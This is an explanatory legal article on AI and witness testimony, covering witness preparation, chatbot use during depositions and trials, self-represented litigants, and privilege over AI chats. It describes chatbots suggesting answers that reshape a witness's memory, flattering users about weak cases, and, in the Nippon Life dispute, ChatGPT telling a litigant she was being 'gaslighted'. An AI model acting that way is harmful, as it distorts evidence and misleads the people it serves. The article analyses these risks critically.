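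Three days later, Brinkema partly relented. Her order in *United States of America v. Zacarias Moussaoui* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2006) let prosecutors call aviation witnesses who had had no contact with Martin, but kept the original witnesses out. This worked because other officials could explain what airport security could have done. A court could not replace the shop worker in the same way, because nobody else saw the crash from the till.

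Martin's agency put her on leave, and federal prosecutors in Philadelphia opened a criminal investigation, according to JURIST's *Moussaoui trial lawyer under criminal investigation for coaching witnesses* (2006). The court also referred her to Pennsylvania's disciplinary board. Her lawyer said the prosecution had "viciously vilified" her.

### A proper comparison and an improper one

*When AI Enters the Prep Room* (Thomas, 2026), an article in a legal technology magazine, recommends using AI to compare statements across transcripts and documents because it can do this faster and more thoroughly than people. The cyclist's lawyer could give an AI system the notes of the three interviews and ask it to list the differences, quoting each witness exactly, without deciding who is right. The result might look like this.

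| Witness | Colour of the light | When the witness saw it | Time of the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop worker | "I think it was red" | Nobody asked | "About ten past five" |
| Bus passenger | "Definitely red" | Nobody asked | "Twenty past" |
| Pedestrian | "It was on amber" | "Just before the van got to the line" | Nobody asked |

The gaps are the most useful entries. The lawyer can go back to the shop worker and the bus passenger separately and ask, "When did you first notice the light?" The lawyer can also look for bus footage or a record of the signal's timing. If the accounts still differ, the lawyer leaves them that way.

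Exact quotations matter because if the system shortens "I think it was red" to "red", the shop worker and the bus passenger will appear to agree when they do not.

The comparison becomes improper if the lawyer asks the system for three statements that all say the light was red before the van reached the line, then sends them to the witnesses to sign. The lawyer knows that the pedestrian remembers amber, so asking him to swear that he remembers red is asking for false testimony about his memory. A less obvious impropriety would be to ask the system what each witness "needs to fix" and read them the answers over the phone. Thomas promises that AI will produce "a cleaner record", which is a good aim if it means clearing up misunderstandings, but not if it means removing the pedestrian's recollection that the light was amber.

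### Asking a witness to reconsider a time

Suppose the lawyer wants the shop worker to reconsider "about ten past five", as the Restatement allows.

An American lawyer may show the witness a till receipt, stamped 5:19, for the sale she was ringing up, or may only tell her that the bus passenger puts the crash at 5:20. The receipt is a much better reason to change her account, because it is a record that nobody's memory has influenced. The passenger's account gives her no new evidence of her own, so if she changes hers to match, she may simply be deferring.

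The lawyer should first ask the witness why she said ten past five. She may have guessed, or looked at the clock because her break was due. If she then changes the time, her statement can say so: "I first thought it was about ten past five. The receipt shows that it was later." The court then has the correct time and knows that her sense of time was unreliable.

An AI system that replies "Are you sure? The other witnesses say 5:20" also prompts her to reconsider. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which students watched a video of a phone theft and then chose someone from a line-up that did not include the thief. Students were more certain of their mistaken choice when told that 97% of police officers had made the same one than when told that only 4% had. Hearing how many schoolchildren agreed made no difference. A witness who regards an AI system as an authority on the case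 might likewise become more certain of her account if it tells her that other witnesses agree.

### Preparing witnesses together

Opinion 508 does not address preparing several witnesses in the same room. It condemns a lawyer who tells witnesses to repeat the same lie, but honest witnesses can also influence each other during a joint session. English law forbids rehearsing even one witness, and *Momodou* treated joint training as much more dangerous.

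Talking to witnesses together about the oath or the layout of the courtroom does little harm if nobody mentions the crash. A joint mock cross-examination on the real facts is a bad idea even where the law permits it, because the shop worker would hear the bus passenger say "definitely red" before she gave her own answer. The van driver's lawyer could later ask all three who was in the room, and their agreement would lose much of its value as evidence. Wright and colleagues recommend that police ask witnesses whether they have talked to each other and no longer treat their memories as independent evidence if they have.

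Lawyers may prepare witnesses together to save time. AI weakens that reason, because software can run three separate practice sessions at once for little more than the cost of one. But separate sessions keep the witnesses apart only if the software does not carry information from one session to another.

### One AI tool for several witnesses

Suppose the cyclist's lawyer loads the whole case file into one practice tool and gives all three witnesses a link to it. The witnesses never meet, but what one remembers can still reach the others in several ways.

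The tool may tell a witness directly that another account conflicts with hers. Playing the van driver's lawyer, it might ask the shop worker, "Another witness was watching the van and says the light was amber. Why should we believe you?" It may also reveal the conflict without mentioning another witness, by asking her six questions about the light and only one about the collision. If it scores her answers for consistency with the file, she can find the majority version by trying different answers. If the tool stores what people type, something the bus passenger enters on Monday may appear in a question to the shop worker on Tuesday.

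The witnesses may not notice any of this. Lord Justice Judge feared that even a trainer who knows nothing about the case could alert a witness to conflicts between the accounts. If he was right, a tool that has read every statement is much more likely to do so.

The risk increases once the trial starts. If the lawyer uploads each day's transcript, letting excluded witnesses use the tool could break an order against disclosing testimony to them, much as Martin's emails did. A lawyer who set up automatic uploads and forgot about them might not have broken the order knowingly, but the judge would still have to decide whether to bar the witnesses from testifying.

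It is safer to keep the full file in a system that only the legal team can use, and to give each witness a separate tool that contains only her own statement or nothing about the case. The lawyer should also turn off any memory that the sessions share. Telling a tool that holds the full file not to reveal other people's evidence would not be enough, because the file could still influence its questions.

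This makes practice less realistic, since the van driver's lawyer will know what the pedestrian said and may use it against the shop worker. If the cyclist's lawyer thinks the shop worker should hear the pedestrian's account before the trial, the lawyer can record the shop worker's own account first, then tell her in person and make a note of what was said.

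## May a witness consult AI while testifying or during a break?

A witness may not take answers from an AI system while a lawyer is questioning her. Whether she may consult one during a break depends mostly on the judge's orders, and an order not to discuss her evidence might not mention AI.

The start of testimony matters more in America than in England. In America, the cyclist's lawyer may rehearse the shop worker's evidence with her on Monday but may not whisper any of it to her while she testifies on Tuesday, whereas English law forbids both.

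### Why the rules tighten once testimony begins

Before the trial, anyone helping the shop worker has to guess what the van driver's lawyer will ask. Once she is testifying, a helper knows the exact question, what she has already said and which answers went badly, and can help her repair them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Villarreal v. Texas* (2026), quoted an old evidence treatise's warning about witnesses who adapt their testimony "to victory rather than to veracity".

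Live help also defeats cross-examination. If the van driver's lawyer asks the witness how she could see the light from the till and a chatbot gives her the answer, the court learns only how well the chatbot handles the question. A witness who practised beforehand still has to answer unexpected questions herself.

Justice Samuel Alito added in a separate opinion that a jury should hear a defendant's story in his own words. The defendant can't give the jury an affidavit his lawyer wrote or play a video of himself reciting a prepared statement, and his lawyer can't pass him notes or speak to him through an earpiece.

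A nervous witness loses some help under this rule. But she can ask the lawyer to repeat a question or say that she doesn't know, and her own side can usually ask further questions afterwards to clear up a muddled answer, all in front of the court.

### ChatGPT at a deposition

In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, Jones was representing herself in a discrimination suit against her employer in a Michigan federal court. Berman (2026), in *Deponent's Use of A.I. to Answer Deposition Questions Barred*, quotes the judge's account of her deposition. Delta's lawyer noticed that Jones seemed to be reading her answers from her screen, and she admitted that she had ChatGPT open. When the lawyer asked whether she was feeding it information during the deposition, she refused to answer and claimed attorney-client privilege, although she confirmed that she had no attorney.

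Judge Susan DeClercq held an emergency video conference that morning. Jones disputed Delta's account. She said she was using ChatGPT to learn how to "proceed legally", much as a lawyer in the room would help by objecting to questions. DeClercq told her not to use ChatGPT, any other AI platform, or "any other person, any other anything" to help her answer. The judge also rejected the claim of privilege because no attorney was there on Jones's behalf.

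Jones had a point about the imbalance, because a witness with a lawyer has somebody to object to improper questions. But federal rules require that lawyer to object without suggesting an answer, and a chatbot asked "Can they ask me this?" may well go on to suggest one. Delta's lawyer could not see what was on Jones's screen. A printed list of common objections would have given her much of the help she needed without the risk of suggesting answers.

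ChatGPT was only one of the reasons DeClercq dismissed the case for good in April 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Case Where Plaintiff Tried to Use ChatGPT in a Deposition is Dismissed* describes nearly a year of warnings over missing documents, incomplete written answers and unsigned medical authorisations. At the deposition, Jones admitted she still had evidence she had not handed over and could not say when she would. DeClercq had already extended the deadlines and made allowances for Jones's disabilities. DeClercq thought a fine would achieve nothing, because the court had already excused Jones from fees she could not afford.

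eDiscovery Today also writes that Jones acknowledged using ChatGPT to help her respond to questions. The passages that Berman quotes show a narrower admission. She had the program open and said she was using it for legal procedure.

### Answers through smart glasses

*UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), the English case that lawyers often mention alongside *Jones*, involved a human coach. Laimonas Jakstys, who claimed that his company owned Oneta, a small property business, testified in the High Court in January 2026 through an interpreter. Judge Agnello wrote that Jakstys kept pausing before he answered. The opposing barrister, Sarah Walker, and the interpreter sitting beside Jakstys both heard interference coming from around him. Walker asked whether he could take off his glasses, which turned out to be smart glasses. A few questions later, a voice began speaking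 from the phone in his jacket.

The judge had Jakstys's solicitor take the glasses and the phone. Jakstys denied that the glasses had been connected to the phone or that he had received answers through them. His call log showed repeated calls that day to a contact named "abra kadabra", the last at 13:27, three minutes before he was due to start testifying. He said this was a taxi driver. He also said he thought ChatGPT had produced the voice, but Judge Agnello found that this explanation lacked "any credibility". Two days after Jakstys's first spell in the witness box, his barrister told the court that someone had robbed Jakstys of both his phones.

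Walker argued that the coach was a Lithuanian lawyer watching the trial by video link, which the judge switched off on the second morning. She found that somebody had helped Jakstys with his answers but did not decide who, and she rejected all of his evidence. His side lost, and Legal Futures' *High Court* reports that the judge ordered it to pay costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous to the winner than the usual basis.

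The judge heard Jakstys's evidence and did not believe it, although Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026) cites the case as an example of a court excluding evidence. The glasses were only one of the judge's reasons. Jakstys's written statements were full of arguments that she thought other people had prepared, he could not answer many questions about them, and he had neglected his duty to disclose documents. A truthful witness who looked at a chatbot once would be in a much stronger position.

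Saara Idelbi, a barrister quoted in Legal Futures, expects AI to coach witnesses next and points out that text on a lens or audio in an earbud might not produce the same interference. She may be right that AI coaching would be harder to catch, because the evidence against Jakstys depended on a noise and a phone call, and an AI system running on the glasses might not need a call.

### When the coach is a lawyer

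Lawyers were prompting witnesses remotely before chatbots could do it. In *Florida Bar v. James* (2021), the Florida Supreme Court suspended a lawyer for 91 days for texting a witness answers during a telephone deposition. The opposing lawyer found out because she received some of the texts by mistake. Arizona suspended the lawyer in *In re Claridge* for sending a client chat messages during a virtual trial. In *Barksdale School Portraits v. Williams* (2021), a federal judge in Massachusetts sanctioned a lawyer for feeding a client answers off camera during a remote deposition.

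In each of these cases the court or regulator could punish a professional who knew the rules. When a witness consults a chatbot on her own initiative, she is the only person the court can hold responsible, and she may not know the rules.

### What a defendant may discuss during a break

The American decisions about breaks concern criminal defendants, who have a Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer's help. In *Geders* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected a complete ban on a defendant talking with his lawyer during an overnight break, because a defendant has subjects besides his testimony to discuss, such as tactics and what the day's events mean for the case.

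In *Perry v. Leeke* (1989), the Court allowed a judge to stop a defendant from talking to his lawyer during a 15-minute break. In so short a time they would almost certainly talk only about his testimony, which he had no constitutional right to discuss at that point.

The two decisions left it unclear whether a judge could allow an overnight conversation but restrict its subject. David Villarreal, on trial for murder in Texas, was testifying that he had stabbed a man in self-defence when the court recessed for 24 hours. The judge told his lawyers they could talk to him about matters such as sentencing but must not "manage" his testimony. The jury convicted him, and he received 60 years in prison.

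The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in February 2026. It ruled that a judge may forbid a defendant and his lawyer to discuss his testimony for its own sake until he has finished testifying, even during an overnight break, but must let them mention it while discussing other topics they have a constitutional right to discuss, such as whether to plead guilty or call a new witness. All nine justices agreed that the order was lawful, although Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch thought the majority had gone further than necessary.

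In Alito's examples, a lawyer may recommend seeking a plea deal because the jury will probably convict, but may not say that the defendant will need a deal unless he corrects three mistakes he made that day or stops scowling. Both conversations concern a plea, but the second also tells the defendant how to testify the next morning.

Villarreal objected that lawyers could not follow such a fine line and would avoid legitimate subjects for fear of crossing it. Jackson accepted that the argument had some force, since lower courts had struck down orders banning all mention of testimony for that reason. But she thought a narrower order avoided the problem because lawyers know what it means to practise or debrief testimony. That seems right for Alito's examples, but a lawyer who honestly explains why a plea now looks sensible will often have to say which answers hurt the client's case, and the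 client can draw his own conclusions from that.

### Opening a chatbot overnight

None of this gives the shop worker a right to consult a chatbot, because she is not a defendant and a chatbot is not a lawyer. In *Geders*, the Court regarded it as a matter for the trial judge whether to order ordinary witnesses not to discuss their evidence, and observed that such witnesses have little else to discuss with the lawyers. A judge could therefore forbid her to discuss her evidence with an AI system until she has finished testifying. A judge could probably give a defendant the same order, as long as he could still talk to his lawyer about protected subjects.

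Suppose the van driver's lawyer asks the witness, "You weren't watching the light at all, were you?" just before the court stops for the day. That evening she types the question into a chatbot and asks what she should have answered. It suggests that she glanced up when she heard the van braking. The next morning she testifies that she did, and she may even believe it. Sequestration is meant to prevent this kind of adjustment. The suggestion is worse than it would have been a month earlier because it answers the one challenge she failed to meet.

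A witness does no harm by asking a chatbot what time the court opens or whether she can claim her bus fare. Looking for her own records is also different from getting a suggested answer, which gives the court nothing to examine except her testimony. The complainant in *R v FGD*, for example, went home in the middle of cross-examination and came back with screenshots that both sides could examine.

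Whether the shop worker breaks a rule by consulting AI depends on the judge's order. *Villarreal* decides what a judge may forbid, and Jackson expressly left open what lawyers may discuss when the judge has forbidden nothing. An American judge might tell the shop worker not to discuss her evidence "with anyone", and she might honestly think that this doesn't cover a chatbot. Judges could avoid the problem by saying "any person or AI system". English barristers generally may not communicate with a witness about the case while she is giving evidence, unless the court or the other side agrees. A witness who has been told that she can't talk to the lawyers may turn to a chatbot because she has nobody else to ask.

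A court should word its order more carefully when a litigant represents himself. If the cyclist is testifying in his own case and also has to question the pedestrian the next day, a ban on all AI help would interfere with his work as an advocate. The distinction in *Villarreal* was designed for conversations with lawyers, but it suits him well. He could ask AI to help him plan his questions for the pedestrian, but not to help him repair his own answers.

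### Breaks in a deposition

The Supreme Court has not set a rule for breaks in depositions, and trial judges disagree. In *Hall v. Clifton Precision* (1993), a federal judge in Pennsylvania barred a witness and lawyer from talking privately once the deposition had begun, even during breaks, except to decide whether to claim a privilege. If they talked anyway, the other side could ask what they had said. In *In re Stratosphere* (1998), a federal court in Nevada found this too strict and let lawyers talk to their clients during breaks the lawyers had not requested.

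Even the more lenient approach protects only conversations with a lawyer. A judge who follows *Hall* probably wouldn't let a witness have the same conversation with ChatGPT over lunch. After each break, the opposing lawyer can ask whether the witness used an AI system and what it suggested, though a claim of privilege might delay the answer.

### A ban on live AI in an Illinois courtroom

Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in southern Illinois, banned live AI use in her court on 30 November 2026 because a lawyer had used it during a hearing. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone Right in the Court Room* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her description of the hearing, which was in an employment case, *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*. Each time she asked a question, the plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, typed on his phone and then read out most of his answer. He admitted using AI when she asked,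 and kept using it after she told him to argue the case himself.

Judge Rosenstengel wrote that Applewhite was "almost entirely dependent" on AI, according to *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026). She did not punish him, and he told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly. Her new rule bars lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial".

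The rule doesn't mention ordinary witnesses, who already have to answer from their own knowledge. It would cover the cyclist if he represented himself, both when he argued and when he testified. It is less clear whether "during trial" includes evenings. Read literally, the phrase could stop him from using AI at home to prepare the next day's questions, which has little to do with the conduct that worried Rosenstengel.

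In a footnote, she also gave instructions to "any AI agent" reading the order. In Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that anyone can yet tell whether such a note will change what AI programs do. A witness's chatbot probably won't read the footnote unless someone gives it the order or it searches for the court's rules.

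### Safeguards for remote testimony

Some lawyers now cite AI as a reason to question a witness in person. In *Templeton v. Osceola*, a Florida case from March 2026 that Berman also describes, the defendant argued that it could not monitor the plaintiff's use of AI at a remote deposition. The judge agreed that the plaintiff had a good reason to appear remotely but found the concern about AI persuasive.

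Bringing the witness to court helps, but Jakstys received his answers while he was in the courtroom. The court had also required his side to give the names, locations and email addresses of anyone watching by video. The judge could tell from that list who was watching, but not whether any of them were sending messages.

For a remote hearing or deposition, a few inexpensive precautions would make secret help harder:

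- The judge or the parties agree in advance on a rule that names AI systems, phones, earbuds and smart glasses, and that covers breaks.
- The witness shows the room on camera, identifies anyone else there and closes every program she doesn't need.
- A second camera shows her hands and screen.
- The lawyers display documents on a shared screen, so she has no reason to open her own files.
- The questioner asks after each break whether she has discussed her evidence with any person or AI system.

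A determined cheat can still hide a device. An honest witness can also look suspicious, since people pause to think, when the connection is slow or while they wait for an interpreter. Besides the pauses, the judge in Jakstys's case had the interference, the voice and the call log. A lawyer who has only the pauses should ask the witness what is on her screen before accusing her.

Some witnesses need technology to take part. If the shop worker were deaf and used glasses that display live captions, taking the glasses away would stop her from following the questions. She should tell the court before the hearing, so the judge can approve the captions and have someone check that the glasses display nothing else.

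## What help may people without a lawyer take from AI?

People without a lawyer may use AI to learn the procedure, sort their documents and plan their arguments. In America they may also use it to practise their own testimony, as long as they don't intend to deceive the court. English courts discourage practising testimony, but it is not a crime there if done honestly.

A self-represented litigant acts as both advocate and witness. Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant for not paying the March rent, and she says she paid it in cash. As her own advocate, she has to find out what the landlord must prove, choose which documents to bring, and question the building manager. As a witness, she has to say what she remembers about the cash. An AI system can safely write her a question for the manager, because a question isn't evidence. But if it writes her answer about the cash, the court may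 mistake the system's guess for her memory.

### What the criminal law forbids

Lawyers' conduct rules don't bind the tenant, but the criminal law does. It mostly punishes deliberate dishonesty.

In England, a sworn witness commits perjury by wilfully making a false statement that matters to the case, knowing that it is false or not believing it to be true. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Public Justice Offences incorporating the Charging Standard* gives the example of a car passenger who falsely says that the driver did not jump a red light. Under the U.S. Code (2024), a person similarly commits federal perjury by wilfully stating under oath something material "which he does not believe to be true". The federal offence also covers written declarations signed under penalty of perjury. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Dunnigan* that false testimony caused by confusion, mistake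 or faulty memory is not perjury. State courts, which hear most evictions, apply their own states' perjury laws.

If the tenant swears that she paid on 5 March when she didn't, she commits perjury if a chatbot suggested the date and she doesn't believe it, but not if practice has convinced her that it is right.

**Witness tampering.** The American federal offence concerns what someone does to "another person", so the tenant can't commit it by rehearsing alone. It could matter if she also discusses testimony with a neighbour who was in the lobby when she handed over the money. According to *Obstruction of Justice*, the Third Circuit's model jury instructions on the subject, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly intimidated, threatened, misled or "corruptly" persuaded someone, intending to influence testimony in a particular federal proceeding. An unsuccessful attempt is enough.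 The Supreme Court has held that only people "conscious of wrongdoing" corruptly persuade.

Asking the neighbour to describe an envelope he never saw would meet that test, but asking him what he saw does not. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Processes* describes a defence for people who acted lawfully and wanted only truthful testimony, but people who use this defence have to prove it themselves. In a state eviction case, state law would apply instead.

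**Perverting the course of justice** is a broader English offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The person must do something that tends to pervert the course of justice and must intend that effect. The offence applies to civil cases too, and the Crown Prosecution Service lists agreeing to give false evidence as an example. Honest rehearsal might conceivably have that tendency, since practice can distort memory, but it lacks the intention.

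English courts disapprove of even honest rehearsal, and the warning in *R v FGD* against preparing with AI applies to a tenant who testifies in her own case. She would not face prosecution for practising honestly, but the judge might trust her evidence less, and she could lose the case as a result.

### How many people go to court alone

In Colorado, 96% of the people and businesses sued in county civil cases filed in the year to June 2026 had no lawyer, compared with 17% of those who filed the cases (Colorado Judicial Branch, *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases*, 2026). Most of these cases are for debt collection, and some are evictions. The count dates from late July, so some parties may have found a lawyer since.

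*Disrupting the Eviction System* (Benfer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of tenants facing eviction nationwide have no lawyer, while 83% of landlords have one. New York City gives eligible tenants a legal right to representation, but fewer than 15,000 of about 50,000 got full representation in court in 2024, according to City Limits.

In England and Wales, neither side had a lawyer in 49% of private family cases in the first quarter of 2026, according to New Law Journal's *Slight improvement in public family law resolution* (2026). Both sides had lawyers in 13%, according to Today's Family Lawyer.

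Researchers have measured AI use mainly through complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI detector on a sample of 1,600 American federal complaints. It found AI-generated text in 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of federal civil cases involving self-represented people rose from its usual 11% to 16.8%. Shah and Levy think this increase is hard to explain without AI, but they don't claim to have proved the cause. Their figures also don't show how many people practise testimony with a chatbot, because that leaves no trace in a court file.

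AI-written complaints do not seem to do better in court. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that courts dismissed 61.1% of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints that showed signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others. The complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law but did not win more often. AI may be encouraging people to bring weak cases, or people with weak cases may be more likely to use it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is more hopeful. It reads Shah and Levy's data as a hint that AI might be helping people get to court without lawyers.

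### What courts tell them

Most court guidance for self-represented litigants concerns the accuracy of documents, especially invented case citations. The English judiciary's October 2025 guidance, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, accepts that chatbots "may be the only source of advice or assistance some litigants receive". The guidance tells judges to ask litigants what checks they have made and to remind them that they are responsible for what they submit.

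Singapore's courts let people use AI to prepare documents but may ask them to declare that they followed the guidance. José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires anyone who uses generative AI for a filing in his cases, with or without a lawyer, to identify the tool and the passages it produced, and to certify that every citation is accurate.

Some American courts forbid self-represented litigants to use AI at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Law schools including Cornell and Stanford use AI tools to teach low-income people how to handle a case without a lawyer. Arteaga's order covers papers filed with the court, so it would not settle whether the tenant may use AI to practise her answers at home.

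The Civil Justice Council's working group left self-represented litigants out of its February proposals on AI and court documents. It did not want to discourage the use of a tool that could improve access to justice, and it noted that no professional regulator oversees these litigants. It thought that requiring them to declare AI use might at least alert judges to possible errors, but that they might ignore the requirement, and it reached no conclusion. Legal Futures reported that, after the consultation, the group was moving towards recognising the "distinct and evolving challenges" that these litigants present.

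The omission of people without a lawyer is understandable, but they are the most likely to submit an AI-written account that no lawyer has checked. The declaration proposed in February could not simply be extended to them, because a lawyer has to sign it.

### Would it be unfair to refuse them practice?

In America, a landlord's lawyer can spend an afternoon asking the building manager hostile questions and discussing his answers. A tenant who can't afford that can have a chatbot ask her similar questions for little or nothing. If AI companies refused to let people practise on the real facts of their cases, the landlord would barely be affected, but the tenant would lose the only practice she is likely to get.

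That is a persuasive argument for letting her practise, but not for writing her answers. It is weaker in England, where the landlord's lawyer is not allowed to rehearse the manager either. An English tenant usually lacks familiarisation, which AI can provide with an invented case.

Practising with AI also has risks that a competent lawyer would reduce, such as bad legal advice. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher suing an Oklahoma school district, filed an AI-assisted motion that cited fictitious cases, and a magistrate judge fined him $500. Bloomberg Government reports that he had already completed an $1,800 certificate course on AI hallucination and ethical use, so an on-screen warning may not help much. An error about the law can also distort testimony. If a chatbot wrongly tells the tenant that a cash payment never counts without a receipt, she may not mention the payment.

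Another risk is flattery. A chatbot that has been given only the tenant's version may tell her that her case is strong, and she may turn down a settlement she should have accepted. She can partly guard against this by asking it for the landlord's best arguments and checking the law with a court self-help centre or a legal-aid office.

A conversation with AI also leaves a record. In February 2026 a Michigan federal judge protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT material, but opponents still ask for such chats. Schwanda Rountree, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, warns that a person's first thoughts about a claim may differ from what they later tell the court in ways that hurt their case.

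### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A federal lawsuit in Chicago could affect how much legal help AI companies are willing to offer. It concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that the settlement ruled this out. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* recounts the insurer's allegations that she uploaded her correspondence with him to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and that ChatGPT replied that she was. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself. According to the complaint quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, then a new lawsuit.

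The insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million (Stanford Law School, *Designed to Cross*). The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026). In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the complaint should target people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026).

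OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a tool that "advances access to justice" and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Kalish thinks these two arguments conflict, but a tool can be useful without intending anything, as a legal handbook is. Nippon's better reply is that it is suing the company, not the chatbot, and that a company is responsible for its product.

Nippon based its licensing claim on a surprising statute. A 1917 Illinois law forbids corporations to provide legal services, but Nippon relied on an older one aimed at unlicensed individuals. In 1841 the state's highest court described the older law as protecting a litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In this case, Dela Torre is the litigant the law would protect, but her opponent, Nippon, brought the claim.

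The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. It concerns legal advice and court filings, so a ruling for Nippon would not directly forbid practice questions. It might still make AI companies warier of helping with any real case. New York legislators are also considering a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

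### A tenant prepares for her hearing

A tenant accused of not paying the March rent has a hearing in May in an American court. She opens a chatbot and dictates what she remembers before asking about the law. She says she withdrew the money and gave it to the building manager in the lobby "a couple of days later". The chatbot prompts her for anything else she remembers about that day, including who was there, and then organizes her account and records.

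| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | She withdrew $1,150 | Bank statement |
| "A couple of days later" | She gave the manager the cash in the lobby | Her memory |
| 6 March | She texted him, "Did the office get the rent?" He did not reply | Her phone |
| 20 March | The landlord demanded the March rent | Letter |

The second entry stays vague because her memory is vague. If she changed it to "5 March" to make it neater, swore to it, and the manager proved that he was away that day, she would lose credibility over a date she never remembered.

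Next, the system suggests that she bring the bank statement, the whole text conversation and any receipts from earlier months, and that she ask quickly whether the lobby camera's footage still exists. She should bring the originals, not an AI summary. The system also tells her that the withdrawal shows she had the money but doesn't show that the manager received it. If she wants the neighbour to testify, she should ask him what he remembers without sending him her chronology.

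The system then plays the landlord's lawyer, asking one question at a time and leaving the answers to her. It asks why she paid in cash, whether she got a receipt, and whether anyone saw her hand over the money. When she answers the receipt question by talking about her text, it points out that she hasn't said whether she got one. She says she didn't ask for one. That answer is true but doesn't help her case, and the system shouldn't offer her a better one. If she asks what she ought to say, it can explain why the lawyer would ask about a receipt and then ask her what happened.

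If she later says that she paid "on 5 March", the system reminds her of her first description and asks what made her remember the date. She may have found a diary entry, or only grown used to the story. The system doesn't score her answers or tell her to sound more certain, and it ends the practice after a round or two.

The AI can help more freely with her work as an advocate. It can draft questions for the manager, such as "Did you receive this text on 6 March?", and a short closing argument based on the documents. She keeps these on a separate page from her own recollections.

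For a hearing in England, she could prepare the chronology and documents in the same way, but she should practise answering questions about an invented dispute, such as damage to a hired car.

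## Can the other side read a witness's AI chats?

The other side can often read a witness's AI chats. American judges have usually protected the chats of people who represent themselves, but they disagree about whether to protect those of parties who have lawyers. A witness who is not a party may have no protection. Even a protected chat can become available to the other side if the witness reads it to refresh her memory before testifying.

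### Two kinds of protection

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice. An opponent cannot overcome it by showing a need for the material, but the client usually loses it by sharing the communication with an outsider. The privilege protects the conversation but not the facts discussed in it. If the cyclist told his lawyer that the light was red, he must still say what colour it was when the van driver's lawyer asks him.

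Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because of litigation, even if it doesn't pass between a client and a lawyer. It is easier to overcome than attorney-client privilege, because an opponent can obtain the material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. But the cyclist can share the material more freely, and generally loses protection only by disclosing it to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary likely to get it.

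Work-product protection fits chatbot use much better than attorney-client privilege does, because a person typing notes about a lawsuit into a chatbot is preparing for litigation but not talking to a lawyer. The judge in *Jones v. Delta* rejected a privilege claim over ChatGPT chats because no lawyer took part in them.

### The 31 documents in *Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. Without his lawyers suggesting it, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on what he might argue about the facts and the law. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed that both protections applied. They argued that he had typed in information he had learned from them, that he had made the documents in order to talk to them, and that he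 later shared the contents with them.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Manhattan judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims. He held that Claude is not an attorney, which by itself defeated the claim of privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy at the time, the company collected users' prompts and Claude's replies, used them for training, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

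Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. Because no lawyer had told him to use Claude, it mattered whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer. That reply is weak evidence of what Heppner intended, because he may never have seen one like it. But the ruling did not depend on this point. Heppner also could not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers later.

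The work-product claim failed for a different reason. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had conceded that he made the documents on his own initiative, and that the documents affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them. Rakoff left open the possibility that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant can when helping a lawyer understand a client's finances.

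Prosecutors who are allowed to read a chat cannot always use it safely in court. According to Law360's *USA v. HEPPNER*, Rakoff suggested that the AI documents could cause problems if they came up at trial. A jury convicted Heppner in May 2026, according to InvestmentNews's *GWG, Beneficient boss guilty of all charges in securities fraud trial* (2026).

### Four rulings the other way

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT from discovery. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco in an employment dispute and had represented herself since her lawyers withdrew. Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she answered that she had used ChatGPT only to help her draft text and that the company "cannot discover what I think".

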